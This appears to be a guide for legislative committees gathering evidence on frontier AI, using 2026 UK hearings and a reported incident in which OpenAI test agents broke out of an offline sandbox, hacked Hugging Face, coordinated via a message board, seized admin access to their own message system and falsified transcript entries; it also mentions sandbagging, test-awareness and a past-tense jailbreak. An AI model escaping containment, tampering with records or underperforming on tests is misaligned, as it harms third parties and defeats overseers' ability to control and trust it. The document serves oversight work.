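# How Legislatures Can Gather Evidence on Frontier AI Capabilities

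## What a legislature has to find out about frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the agents companies build on them. A general-purpose model handles many kinds of task, such as writing text, producing images or operating a computer. An agent uses such a model to pursue a goal over many steps, with tools and little human supervision. Few companies can train a leading model because the data, staff and computing power cost hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment for governments to which more than 100 experts contributed. Legislatures are now deciding what rules those companies should follow, and the companies hold much of the evidence legislators need.

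The models at the frontier change quickly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 and o3 as examples for March 2025. Eleven months later, Bengio and colleagues listed Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. Sarah Edwards, a member of the UK House of Commons, explained the "frontier AI race" to the public as "the global competition to build and control the most advanced AI systems" (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). That is a fair description, but a law needs a more precise definition than "most advanced", and a list of model names will be out of date before the law takes effect.

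### Capability, propensity and who measures them

A capability is something a model can do when set up and prompted well, while a propensity is something it tends to do in given circumstances. For example, most people with a licence can drive past a school at twice the speed limit, and a few minutes on an empty track would prove it. The track test would not show whether they do so when they are late for work on a weekday morning, which is a matter of propensity. For that, you would want their record of speeding fines. Similarly, a witness who shows that a model can write working attack code has not shown that it attacks other people's computers. Evidence that a model has done something does, however, show that it can.

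Capability and propensity are both hard to measure. Capability depends on the set-up, because a model with more computing time for intermediate steps, or with outside software such as a calculator, can finish tasks that it fails without them. So when a witness says that a model cannot do something, the witness means that nobody has yet got it to do so with the tools and time they gave it. Propensity is hard to measure because a model may behave better during a test than in real use, as driving test candidates do while the examiner is in the car. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, and that in some experiments models have performed below their true ability.

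A developer is a company that trains frontier models. An evaluator is a public or private body outside the developer that tests the models or checks the developer's claims about them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government evaluator that tests models by agreement with developers, so its access depends on their consent. Its US counterpart, CAISI, has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press in *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Legislators also cannot count on reading everything that a government evaluator finds. In August 2026, Khanna (2026), a Democrat in the House of Representatives, complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI no longer published its results on content manipulation by Chinese models.

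### What a committee does

A legislative committee is a small group of members who study a subject on behalf of their chamber. They call witnesses, ask for papers and publish a report. In the US Congress, the same committee usually also amends the bills in its field. At Westminster, select committees investigate and separate legislative committees go through bills, according to the Hansard Society's *Select Committees* (2019). The House of Commons has a select committee for each government department, with up to 11 members who choose their own line of inquiry. The government usually has 60 days to reply to their recommendations, according to UK Parliament. It can reject them, so a select committee that wants a rule must still persuade a minister or the members who handle the bill.

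A legislative committee has to judge whether a new law would be a good one, relying almost entirely on evidence that other people produced. Other institutions also establish facts about companies, but for different purposes. A regulator applies rules the legislature has already made to firms it supervises year after year. A court decides a dispute about particular events under existing law. A laboratory produces new evidence and can repeat a test if somebody doubts the result.

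That leaves legislators poorly placed to settle a technical disagreement. Democratic Audit's *Audit 2017* (2017) described evidence-taking by Commons committees as old-fashioned and said it produces a mass of claim and counter-claim that committees lack the staff and expertise to assess, beyond a rough judgement of plausibility. The criticism is nine years old and concerned government policy in general. Frontier AI probably makes the problem worse, because two witnesses who disagree about a model may have tested different versions of it with different tools, and members cannot test it themselves under either set of conditions.

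Committees can draw on the knowledge of better-placed bodies. In June the Commons Treasury Committee wrote to a regulator, the Bank of England, about frontier AI (*Correspondence to Bank of England on frontier AI models*, 2026). In a four-page letter dated 29 November, the AI Security Institute (2026) set out its main conclusions for the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, who reported them to the Liaison Committee of select committee chairs the next day. The members therefore received the technical staff's judgement in summary and at second hand, with little time to prepare questions about the tests behind it.

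### Four questions, and who can answer them

Bengio and colleagues organise their assessment around three questions: what general-purpose AI can do and how that might change, what risks it poses, and how well the available methods manage those risks. Someone writing a rule is better off splitting the first question in two, because what AI can do now and how fast that is changing require different evidence from different people.

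**What can models do now?** Developers know most about this, because they hold the results of their internal tests and run internal systems more capable than anything they sell. An academic who studies the public product, or a member of a committee's staff with a subscription, sees a weaker system. Evaluators see more when developers give them access. In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups told the leaders of the US Senate that neither lawmakers nor the public had meaningful insight into what the models can do. The groups were arguing for binding law, which gave them a reason to put it strongly, but Bengio and colleagues, who recommend no policy, describe much the same imbalance. They say developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in development and how their models scored, and keep much of that to themselves. Even full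 disclosure of scores would not settle the question, because good test results do not reliably predict performance in real work, and models that excel at hard problems can still fail at some simple ones.

**How fast is that changing?** Answering this takes a series of results from comparable tasks given to successive generations of models. Evaluators that have kept testing for years hold such series, and AISI has one for cyber tasks. Developers can add early knowledge of the models they will release next. Nobody has good evidence about the longer run. Bengio and colleagues consider a plateau, steady progress and a dramatic acceleration all plausible between now and 2030, so a witness who gives a confident date is forecasting, and members should ask what the forecast is based on.

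**What harm could follow in real conditions?** Cyber security agencies, hospitals, banks, the police and victims see the damage and hold much of the evidence. Developers hold the rest in their records of how customers use and misuse the models. Tests alone can miss harm. In one study that Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers adjusted language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, but their scores on standard tests stayed close to those of the more reliable versions. There are still few systematic figures on how common and serious most AI harms are.

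Press reports about an AI incident can state as fact what officials have only inferred. In late November 2026 a cyberattack forced Britain's Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. 10 Downing Street said in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that the speed and nature of the attack suggested AI tools had enabled it, and that investigations were continuing. The Associated Press reported the link as a fact the Prime Minister had disclosed, and ITPro, in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, wrote of a major AI-fuelled attack. A committee that wants to cite the attack should ask the investigators what they have established.

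**Do existing safeguards work?** Developers apply some safeguards themselves, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests or monitoring its users. They know how they built these safeguards, and the best evidence of whether they work comes from people who try to break them, inside the company or at an evaluator. Such attacks have become harder but still succeed. Researchers have bypassed safety training simply by rewording a harmful request in the past tense. Results for one model may also be weak evidence about another. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can download the model, which makes its safeguards easier to remove.

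Other safeguards belong to society, and the department whose services went down knows more about those than any AI company does. AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to its letter quoted in The Straits Times article *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A developer who assures a committee that these techniques will suffice is therefore claiming more than the government's own testers could confirm, although AISI's finding is not a prediction that they will fail.

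### The evidence dilemma

Legislators will rarely have full answers to these questions when they have to decide. AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. They do not try to settle how much evidence is enough, which researchers openly dispute.

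Legislators may lack information about frontier AI for two reasons. The first is a gap in the science, since developers themselves cannot always predict what a new model will do or explain why it produced a given answer. The second is unequal access, where somebody has the information but has not shared it. A committee can address unequal access by asking for the information and insisting on an answer, but questioning witnesses will not produce information that nobody has. When a developer does not answer, members should therefore find out whether the company lacks the information or is withholding it. If the company lacks it, the remedy is research, or a rule that requires somebody to do the testing.

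Faster progress in late 2026 has sharpened the dilemma. AISI had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months; by February 2026 it was doubling in under five months, and the strongest models since then have improved faster still, as ITPro reported on 1 December. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that Britain had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. That count is better evidence of harm than AISI's tests, but weaker evidence of capability, because it also depends on how many criminals use the tools and how often victims and investigators recognise their use.

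Expert views have also changed. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control in any lasting way. By the end of November, AISI believed that, on the current course, capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them, though it stressed that it remained highly uncertain. AISI's claim is about a trend rather than the systems available in February, so it does not refute the earlier judgment. But a committee that relied only on the February text would have missed AISI's warning.

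Parliaments work more slowly than AI develops. Major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Bengio and two of his co-authors found even a yearly report too slow. In October 2025 they published an interim update to their nine-month-old first edition and explained why in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. Committee inquiries are shorter, but their evidence can also go out of date. The Commons Business and Trade Committee opened an inquiry into AI and the workforce on 10 March 2026 and stopped taking written evidence on 3 April. Its written evidence therefore predates the summer's incidents involving groups of AI agents, which the American campaign groups cited to the Senate in September.

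### Writing down the decision

Because the evidence will be incomplete and will become outdated, an inquiry's first step is to write down the decision it is meant to inform. At Westminster, the natural place for this is the terms of reference, which the Institute for Government describes as a short statement of scope and purpose that a committee usually publishes at the start. Many terms of reference name only a subject. The Business and Trade Committee set out "to better understand the opportunities and costs" of AI for businesses and workers and to recommend priorities to the government (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Its call for evidence covered topics from the sectors adopting AI to infrastructure, skills and regulation (Homecare Association, notice of the same title, 2026). For its hearing on 14 April, the committee asked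 where the UK stood in the global race to develop and regulate frontier AI.

Members can reasonably want to know these things, but no answer would give a minister reason to do one thing rather than another, and a witness can reply to all of them truthfully without disclosing anything new. "Study AI risk" has the same defect even more clearly. A more useful question is whether independent testing before release should be compulsory, and for which models, because that choice is still open. The American groups want mandatory, independent audits, whereas the British government has so far asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

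The committee can also use the narrower question to decide what evidence to collect. Compulsory testing makes sense only if voluntary testing leaves something out, so the committee needs cases in which a developer refused, delayed or restricted an outside test, and cases in which outsiders found a danger that the company had missed. Testing before release may be too late, because developers use their strongest systems internally first; the groups that wrote to the Senate want systems examined before internal use as well. To judge whether testing is independent, the committee needs to know who pays the testers and who decides what they may publish.

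A legislature needs a threshold to decide which models a rule covers, and Bommasani and colleagues advise legislators to state the outcome they want before they choose one. A rule aimed at dangerous abilities might count the computing power used in training, while one aimed at widespread effects might count users. Either measure can go out of date, so Bommasani and colleagues also recommend a procedure for replacing the measure as well as adjusting the number. For example, developers can now improve a model's performance by giving it more computing power when it answers, which a threshold based on training compute does not capture.

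Legislators can usually turn a broader concern into a decision in the same way. Worry about AI and cyber security, for instance, might lead them to ask whether developers should have to report serious incidents to the government, and how soon. They could compare Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would give providers of essential services 24 hours to report a serious attack.

It helps if the committee records at the same time which findings would change its mind. The case for compulsion would be much weaker if outside testers who worked alongside developers had never found anything important that the companies' own tests missed, and much stronger if they had repeatedly found such things too late to affect a release. The witnesses to call first are therefore the evaluators who have done this testing and the developers who can confirm or contest their account.

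## Running a broad inquiry

In a broad inquiry, a committee looks across several AI developers rather than at a single event. It studies what AI systems can do, how people use them, what risks they bring and how well safeguards work. The House of Commons business committee did this in two stages in 2026. In March, as the Business and Trade Committee, it opened an inquiry into AI and the workforce. On 13 October, renamed the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, it opened another into AI adoption, safety and governance. Five weeks later it published a report calling for a new law.

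### Scope and written evidence

A committee usually publishes its terms of reference with a call for written evidence, which anyone may answer. The workforce inquiry's call, as the Homecare Association relayed it, did not mention testing frontier models, so the committee had little reason to expect submissions on that subject. By September, members most wanted to ask about testing.

The committee dropped the general call for evidence for its October inquiry. Its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), promised narrower calls, each with specific questions for one strand of the work. The committee also said the inquiry would stay open after individual reports so that members could return to unanswered questions. This suits a subject that changes every month, but it makes the committee depend more on people it already knows about. For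 example, a hospital that had trouble with an AI agent in August received no general invitation to describe it.

### Witnesses and the order of panels

The Business and Trade Committee chose two British professors, Neil Lawrence of Cambridge and Wendy Hall of Southampton, for its 14 April hearing on the frontier AI race. Both rejected the idea of a race. Lawrence said it distracted the country from problems in health, social care and education, according to the transcript. Hall accused the companies of crying wolf. Anthropic had recently called its model Mythos too dangerous to release, and she recalled that OpenAI had said the same of a GPT model in 2019. She accepted that some of this was real caution, but thought AI was moving more slowly than its makers claimed and there was still time to work out how to measure its safety.

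The two professors agreed on almost everything, and there was no other witness to contest their views. A third witness, from AISI, might have been able to tell members what Mythos could do. Without that testimony, members had to weigh a company's announcement against a professor's long experience of such announcements.

In June the Business and Trade Committee heard from groups representing start-ups and small businesses. On 8 July it took evidence on skills and then questioned three ministers in the inquiry's final panel. Committees often leave ministers until last so that members can put other people's evidence to them. John Cooper, for example, told the ministers what the committee had heard at Newcastle University: a household-name company had asked the university to "give us AI" without knowing what it wanted. Blair McDougall, one of the ministers, agreed that businesses found the subject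 confusing, according to the committee's July transcript.

In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to AISI's director that the committee had requested a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. AISI then proposed a date in the party conference recess, when members would be away, and the committee had still not met the institute. Byrne called the meeting central to the evidence the committee needed to finish the workforce inquiry. A committee that wants technical evidence should schedule its meeting with the testers first, because their briefing will help members ask developers and ministers better questions.

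### Written questions before the hearing

Written questions give a company time to check its facts and make it harder for a witness to put off a question by promising to answer later. The Treasury Committee used them in September 2025, when it wrote to six technology companies about AI in finance, according to MLex's *OpenAI, Microsoft UK, Meta asked about AI use in finance* (2025). On 22 September 2026 the business committee sent ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. They covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release, as the Argentine news site Infobae reported. The companies had a week to say whether they would attend a hearing. The committee also wanted written answers beforehand, according to LBC's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns*. The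 committee said it was "inviting" the companies, which carries no legal force, although LBC wrote that MPs had "summoned" them.

The committee gave examples of its questions in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026). One began "Should AI companies be allowed to decide for themselves" whether their models need independent testing. The wording suggests the answer, and a company can reply with a statement of policy. Another asked whether firms accept mandatory reporting of serious incidents, which it listed as deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and signs that human control may be failing. This question is better because a company that says yes has agreed to something specific.

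Questions about past conduct would have added more. In January 2026 a parliamentarian asked the government whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI access to their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had done with Gemini 3. The AI minister replied in *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026) that the government gives no running commentary on which models are being tested. The developers also know the answer, so a committee can ask each of them to list every model it released in the past year, with the date AISI first had access, the version it received and the release date. Late or missing access dates would be direct evidence for compulsory testing, though a full set of early dates would count against it.

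Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had already put a checkable question to the same minister on 4 September. In July, OpenAI agents had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In the House of Commons letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked which reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether the minister thought them adequate. She asked for a reply within two weeks and said she would publish it with her letter. The two committees were now working on much the same subject in the same month, so their staff have good reason to share answers.

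### The hearing of 13 October

The committee divided the afternoon into three panels an hour apart, as it set out in *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). The first panel was Daniel Kokotajlo, Aengus Lynch, Steven Adler and Geoffrey Irving, whom the committee introduced as former OpenAI and Anthropic employees who had left over safety concerns. Representatives of the four developers followed, and members put the first panel's evidence to them straight away. The last panel was Henry de Zoete, the director of AISI, and two senior civil servants, who could say whether the companies had described their work with the institute correctly.

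This is a good order for checking claims, but an hour for four companies leaves about fifteen minutes each, including questions. The companies also sent policy executives, who can say with authority what their employers want from the law but are less likely to know how an engineer set up a particular test. A committee that wants to examine test results should ask for the person who ran the tests.

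Members asked the developers whether AI safety needed binding rules. Eight days earlier, the New York City Council had questioned the same four companies under oath, according to ABC Color's *Las empresas de IA defienden sus controles de seguridad* (2026). The council's speaker, Julie Menin, asked the companies to commit to withholding any model that failed an internal test or an evaluation by outsiders the company had not chosen. The council also asked about measuring risk.

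| Developer | London: should rules be binding? | New York: failed tests and the measurement of risk |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, because voluntary commitments are not enough | Called independent evaluation one of the most important parts of the process, and measuring risk intricate |
| OpenAI | Some should be, starting with incident reporting | Would not release models it did not consider safe, and had delayed releases before |
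| Google | Its priority was to work on standards | Science could not yet give precise probabilities for some catastrophic risks |
| Meta | Welcomed the fact that the UK already had sector regulators | Described several layers of safety measures and did not want to be imprecise about risk |

The London question was useful because all four companies had to answer it. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had come, members could have left believing that the industry wanted regulation. Google DeepMind and Meta did not endorse binding rules, though that does not mean they opposed them.

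The New York question was harder to answer because Menin asked about a specific rule. ABC Color reported that none of the four gave a plain yes, and OpenAI's answer left the company to judge what was safe. A company can easily support regulation in general until somebody proposes a particular obligation, so a committee should ask about the clause it is thinking of recommending.

Infobae reported that Byrne told Wired the hearing was meant to expose the companies' differences and to show that voluntary self-regulation could not be trusted. The hearing did expose a disagreement about what the law should be, but that is weak evidence of whether companies keep their own safety rules. To show that they don't, members would need cases in which a company broke one.

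Members also asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if AISI or the intelligence services warned them that a model was dangerous. Anthropic's representative, Liam Booth-Smith, said the company would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said his company could halt training or deployment if it controlled the model. Both added that other firms sometimes run their models on infrastructure the developer does not fully control, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Anyone drafting a power to stop a model would therefore have to decide whether it should also apply to the hosting company.

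Cat Little, the top civil servant at the Cabinet Office, then confirmed that all of the British testing regime is voluntary for the moment. De Zoete said AISI does not certify models and cannot stop a company from releasing one it considers dangerous. The voluntary basis was already public, although the committee presented part of the officials' evidence as an admission. *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2025) had told Parliament a year earlier that AISI tested models "in voluntary collaboration" with developers. But the hearing put the point on record from the people in charge, which makes it difficult for a minister to dispute later.

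### From testimony to findings

The committee published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. Westminster transcripts number each question, and reports cite those numbers in footnotes, so readers can often trace a finding to a witness. Tracing the committee's findings is worthwhile because some have much stronger support than others.

The officials' evidence is the firmest, because they were describing the limits of their own arrangements, which people seldom exaggerate, and their account agrees with the earlier parliamentary answer. It supports two of the ten gaps the committee identified in British safeguards: the government has no statutory power to obtain access to models, and no power to restrict or halt their deployment.

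The developers supplied much of the evidence on three more gaps: the missing definitions of harm and acceptable risk, the lack of independent verification, and the lack of required safety evidence before release. All of them assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models. But they apply different thresholds, and each company judges whether its own system meets them, according to a summary by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers. For example, LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told* reported Duff Gordon's account that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not refuse enough requests and its alignment had not progressed enough. He gave this as proof that the company takes safety seriously. It is some evidence of that, but it also means that OpenAI alone made the decision and could have decided otherwise.

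The finding that whistleblowers are poorly protected comes from the former employees, who described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial reasons to keep quiet. They have first-hand knowledge of this, and the committee could confirm much of it by asking for the contracts. The same witnesses are probably also the source of a much larger claim, that frontier AI is advancing faster than our ability to manage its risks. The committee supports that claim by citing four passages by question number alone. These most likely come from the start of the October hearing, because the numbers are all low and the committee names the April hearing in full when it cites it. People who resigned over safety are well placed to describe what they saw, but their view of the general trend needs support from witnesses who didn't resign.

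The committee identified two gaps more from the summer's incidents than from any witness: weak controls on training, internal use and containment, and the lack of mandatory incident reporting. It could also cite OpenAI's acceptance that reporting should be compulsory. The other two gaps concern models whose release cannot be reversed, and liability and redress. What the companies said about other firms hosting their models is relevant to both.

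Some of the committee's economic claims are weaker. It wrote that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output, which it calculated from the top of an OECD range of 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth. The bottom of the range would give about £12 billion. The committee also wrote that the UK could become a global leader in exporting AI assurance (the testing and checking of AI products). Its footnote cites Hall's evidence in April, in which she said that Britain "could lead" in this industry but gave no figures.

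The committee recommended an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI, with the power to delay a release or pause high-risk training. Its list of ten gaps is not enough on its own to justify the bill. Six of the gaps are things the committee calls missing, lacking or absent, and it is fairly easy to show that a country lacks a power but harder to show that the lack has done damage. A minister would look for actual cases in which tests were refused or late.

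The government's reply is due in mid-January 2027 under the usual 60-day rule, though the public may not see it until months later. The government answered the same committee's earlier report on investment in 40 days, but the committee took another three months to publish the answer, on 21 October, according to *Investing in the UK economy* (2026). Developers can release a new generation of frontier AI models in that time.

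### The human rights committee

Another Westminster committee, the Joint Committee on Human Rights, reached a similar recommendation more slowly. The committee, whose members come from both Houses, opened its AI inquiry on 25 July 2025 and questioned its last witnesses on 25 February 2026, according to UK Parliament's *Oral evidence transcript* (2026). It published its report in September 2026, fourteen months after opening the inquiry. The business committee published its report five weeks after its October hearing, although it had by then been studying AI for half a year.

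The Joint Committee on Human Rights used a general call for evidence and chose a wider range of witnesses. One hearing began with a panel on broad questions, which included Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body. A panel on how AI already affects people's rights followed, according to UK Parliament's transcript. The committee later questioned private companies about possible solutions. It also put Ethan Mollick, who studies how people use AI at work, beside Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone can control highly advanced AI. With such a pair, members can ask each witness where the other is wrong. Staff who want to quote Mollick and Yampolskiy's exchange should look for a corrected version, because the committee released the transcript before the witnesses had checked it.

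The committee concluded that existing laws apply mainly when someone uses an AI system, which leaves responsibility with users rather than designers. It also found that regulators lack the power to test systems before release or block them. In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, it called for a new bill and a single AI regulator.

Several regulators, however, had told the committee that their greatest obstacle was a lack of resources rather than of legal powers, as reported in Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*. These views can both be true, since a regulator may have enough power for its present duties but not enough money to use it, while nobody has the power to test a model before release. But a bill that grants new powers without a budget would not address the regulators' complaint.

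The two committees that want an AI bill are only partly independent of each other. One started from business and the other from rights, but both relied on the fact that AISI works by consent, and both questioned Rob Sherman of Meta. Someone comparing reports should count the separate sources behind a finding rather than the committees that repeat it.

The human rights committee also cited the July break-in by OpenAI's agents as evidence that AI can override instructions, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. This brought the report up to date, but the break-in happened five months after the last hearing, so members could not question anyone about it in public. A short extra session would have let them hear OpenAI's account alongside its critics'.

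### How witness lists tilt a result

A committee can question every witness fairly and still reach a lopsided conclusion if it invites the wrong mix of people. The law professor Michael Geist raised this problem in Canada in April 2026, when he analyzed the 43 witnesses who had appeared before the House of Commons heritage committee.

The British business committee's choice of witnesses should be examined in the same way. Both April witnesses doubted the companies' account of fast progress, while the opening panel in October consisted of people with strong safety concerns. A member who attended only the April hearing would have come away with a very different idea of the subject from one who attended only the October hearing. The report warns that Chinese developers are producing powerful models whose weights anyone can download, but no Chinese developer sat on the October panels. Nor did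 any hospital, bank or other large user of AI, although the committee had promised to test official and company accounts against the experience of those affected.

Committees also tend to call the same people. Lawrence appeared at the first hearing of a House of Lords inquiry in September 2023, according to the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023), and again at the business committee's in April 2026. It is fine to hear a well-informed witness twice, but each repeat witness takes a place that someone with different evidence could have had. Before issuing invitations, staff can list the main claims they expect to hear and who would dispute each one. If they have not named anyone who would, the witness list is incomplete. They can also ask each witness to name their most persuasive critic, and then invite that person.

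### How conclusions age

In its February 2024 report on the Lords inquiry, the Communications and Digital Committee (2024) considered fears about threats to human existence exaggerated. It also thought the government had taken too narrow a view of AI safety and should turn towards opportunities and nearer risks, according to SCL's *House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes report about LLMs* (2024). ITPro covered the report under the headline *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*.

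Later committees were more worried. In September 2026 the human rights committee warned of AI systems that spread harm beyond human control. In November the business committee listed loss of control among the risks that may outpace our ability to manage them. Neither committee showed that human extinction is likely, so they did not quite refute the Lords report. But they had evidence that nobody had in 2024, most importantly that agents had broken out of tests. A minister who relied on the Lords report today would be using a judgement about much weaker systems.

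Other findings from 2024 have lasted better. The Lords committee warned of a "real and growing" risk of regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to suit themselves. That warning still matters when two leading developers ask for binding rules, since obligations that a large company can easily afford may keep out a small one. In May 2024 the Commons science committee worried that AISI might struggle to get models before release because it could not compel companies to provide them. The institute had already said it would not designate any system as safe, according to Gilbert + Tobin's *Will the UK's unique AI regulatory model survive its election*. De Zoete told MPs much the same more than two years later.

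Findings about what AI can do may last only a few months, whereas findings about legal powers hold until the law changes. A committee should therefore give a date and a model name with every statement about capability. In April, for example, Hall treated the warnings about Mythos largely as marketing in her evidence. In October Booth-Smith told the same committee that Mythos was finding tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities a month. His figure came from the company selling the model, so it does not settle the disagreement, but it is specific enough for AISI to check.

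### Starting from a scientific synthesis

A committee can start from the latest International AI Safety Report, which Bengio and colleagues published in February 2026, instead of establishing the basic science itself. Staff can pick out the passages that bear on the committee's decision and ask a few specialists, including at least one critic, which of them are now wrong or out of date. Hearings can then concentrate on those points. For a decision about compulsory testing, for example, the report already explains that models sometimes behave differently when tested, so members can ask AISI whether the problem has grown since February.

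Witnesses can also judge government plans against the synthesis. According to UK Parliament's transcript, one witness told the human rights committee that the government had announced no plans to deal comprehensively with the risks set out in the edition current at the time. Members could put that criticism to a minister without first deciding whether every risk in the document was real.

The synthesis predates the July break-in. A committee also cannot learn from it which developers gave AISI early access this year, whether Meta would accept mandatory incident reporting, or whether a British regulator has the staff to enforce a new law. The committee has to get those answers from the companies and officials. Scientists also cannot decide how much risk the public should accept in return for the benefits of AI. The business committee assigned that decision to ministers, who answer to Parliament,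 with AISI supplying the technical evidence.

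## Investigating a single incident

An incident investigation establishes what happened in a single event, why it happened, who knew and what they did about it. Both British committees cited the July break-in at Hugging Face, but neither had set out to investigate it. Members of the US Congress did try, mostly by letter. In the same weeks, OpenAI let three outside researchers study the agents' records on its premises.

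OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could exploit software flaws, using a set of tasks called ExploitGym. It ran tens of thousands of agents with reduced safeguards, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Some agents got online anyway and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face reported that the only customer content they opened was five datasets that seemed related to such tests, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The damage was small for an attack of that size, but legislators were alarmed because no human had directed it and because OpenAI did not learn that its agents were responsible until after Hugging Face had detected them.

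### Preserving the records

Companies routinely delete data, so an investigator's first letter should ask them to stop. On 3 August, the attorneys general of 15 US states sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), listing 11 categories of material to keep. These included everything about the unreleased model, notes that an agent had reportedly left for later versions of itself, and staff complaints about how the company supervised its tests. The attorneys general warned that a court could penalise OpenAI if it failed to keep the material, and demanded that it not punish whistleblowers.

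Some evidence had already been lost. On 6 July, a week before the attack ended, OpenAI replaced an internal system that agents had been misusing, which erased the messages the agents had left there. This account comes from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), the report of the three researchers who worked at OpenAI. The replacement was part of a repair, but deleting evidence in good faith hinders an investigation as much as deleting it deliberately to hide something.

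The agents also threatened the reliability of the records. Wijk and colleagues found falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined, all of them small experiments. By 19 July, agents had also gained administrator permissions over the system that held their messages. The next day, OpenAI made the copy that the researchers used. The researchers thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages in a way that mattered, but they could not rule it out. People used to other kinds of accident may not think to ask whether the system under investigation could have altered the records, since an aircraft, for example, cannot edit its own flight recorder.

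A preservation request should cover the original logs, every copy with the time it was made, and the model itself. OpenAI told the researchers that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model behind most of the attack, and they could not run it. If a company deletes such a model, nobody can test whether it would act the same way again.

### Fixing a timeline

A useful timeline gives the source of each date, since some dates come from records and others from one party's word. The early part of this timeline relies heavily on OpenAI as a source. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat in the House of Representatives, took several dates in his 2 September letter to the company from the published reports (Casar, 2026).

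| Date in 2026 | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents first get past OpenAI's barrier to the internet | Published reports, as summarised by Casar |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to an internal system | OpenAI, and one transcript seen by Wijk and colleagues |
| 27 June | OpenAI's security systems flag suspicious activity | Published reports, as summarised by Casar |
| 4–6 July | Agents cause an outage; OpenAI investigates and replaces the system | OpenAI, as told to Wijk and colleagues |
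| 7 July | OpenAI approves a restart of the tests | OpenAI, as told to Wijk and colleagues |
| 8 July | Agents set up the message board they later use to coordinate | Transcripts and messages |
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face grows to hundreds of agents | Transcripts and messages |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts the agents off | Hugging Face, supported by the transcripts |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion | Public statement |
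| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible | Public statement |

The best-supported date is 13 July, because Hugging Face and the agents' transcripts are separate sources and they agree.

Published figures for the length of the attack vary. Casar and his colleagues wrote in a 10 August letter that an agent had spent more than four days loose on the internet (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). California's attorney general put the attack at roughly two and a half days in the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. Both figures can be right, because Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, but the activity inside its own systems took up only about two and a half days of that period, as IBTimes UK reported. Staff should record which events they treat as the start and end of the attack.

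The timeline also casts doubt on Casar's complaint that OpenAI let its evaluations continue after the warnings of 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI told the researchers that it paused a number of evaluations after the second warning, made its repair and then restarted. Some tests may have run throughout, so Casar may still be right. But if there was a pause, members should ask why OpenAI thought two days' work had fixed the problem, rather than why nobody reacted.

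### Establishing what the agents did

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Ryan Greenblatt, the chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, joined them under contract. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July, but went back twice in August and spent six days there in all. METR took no payment, although it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. The three had more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and written reasoning. They also spoke in some depth to nine OpenAI researchers.

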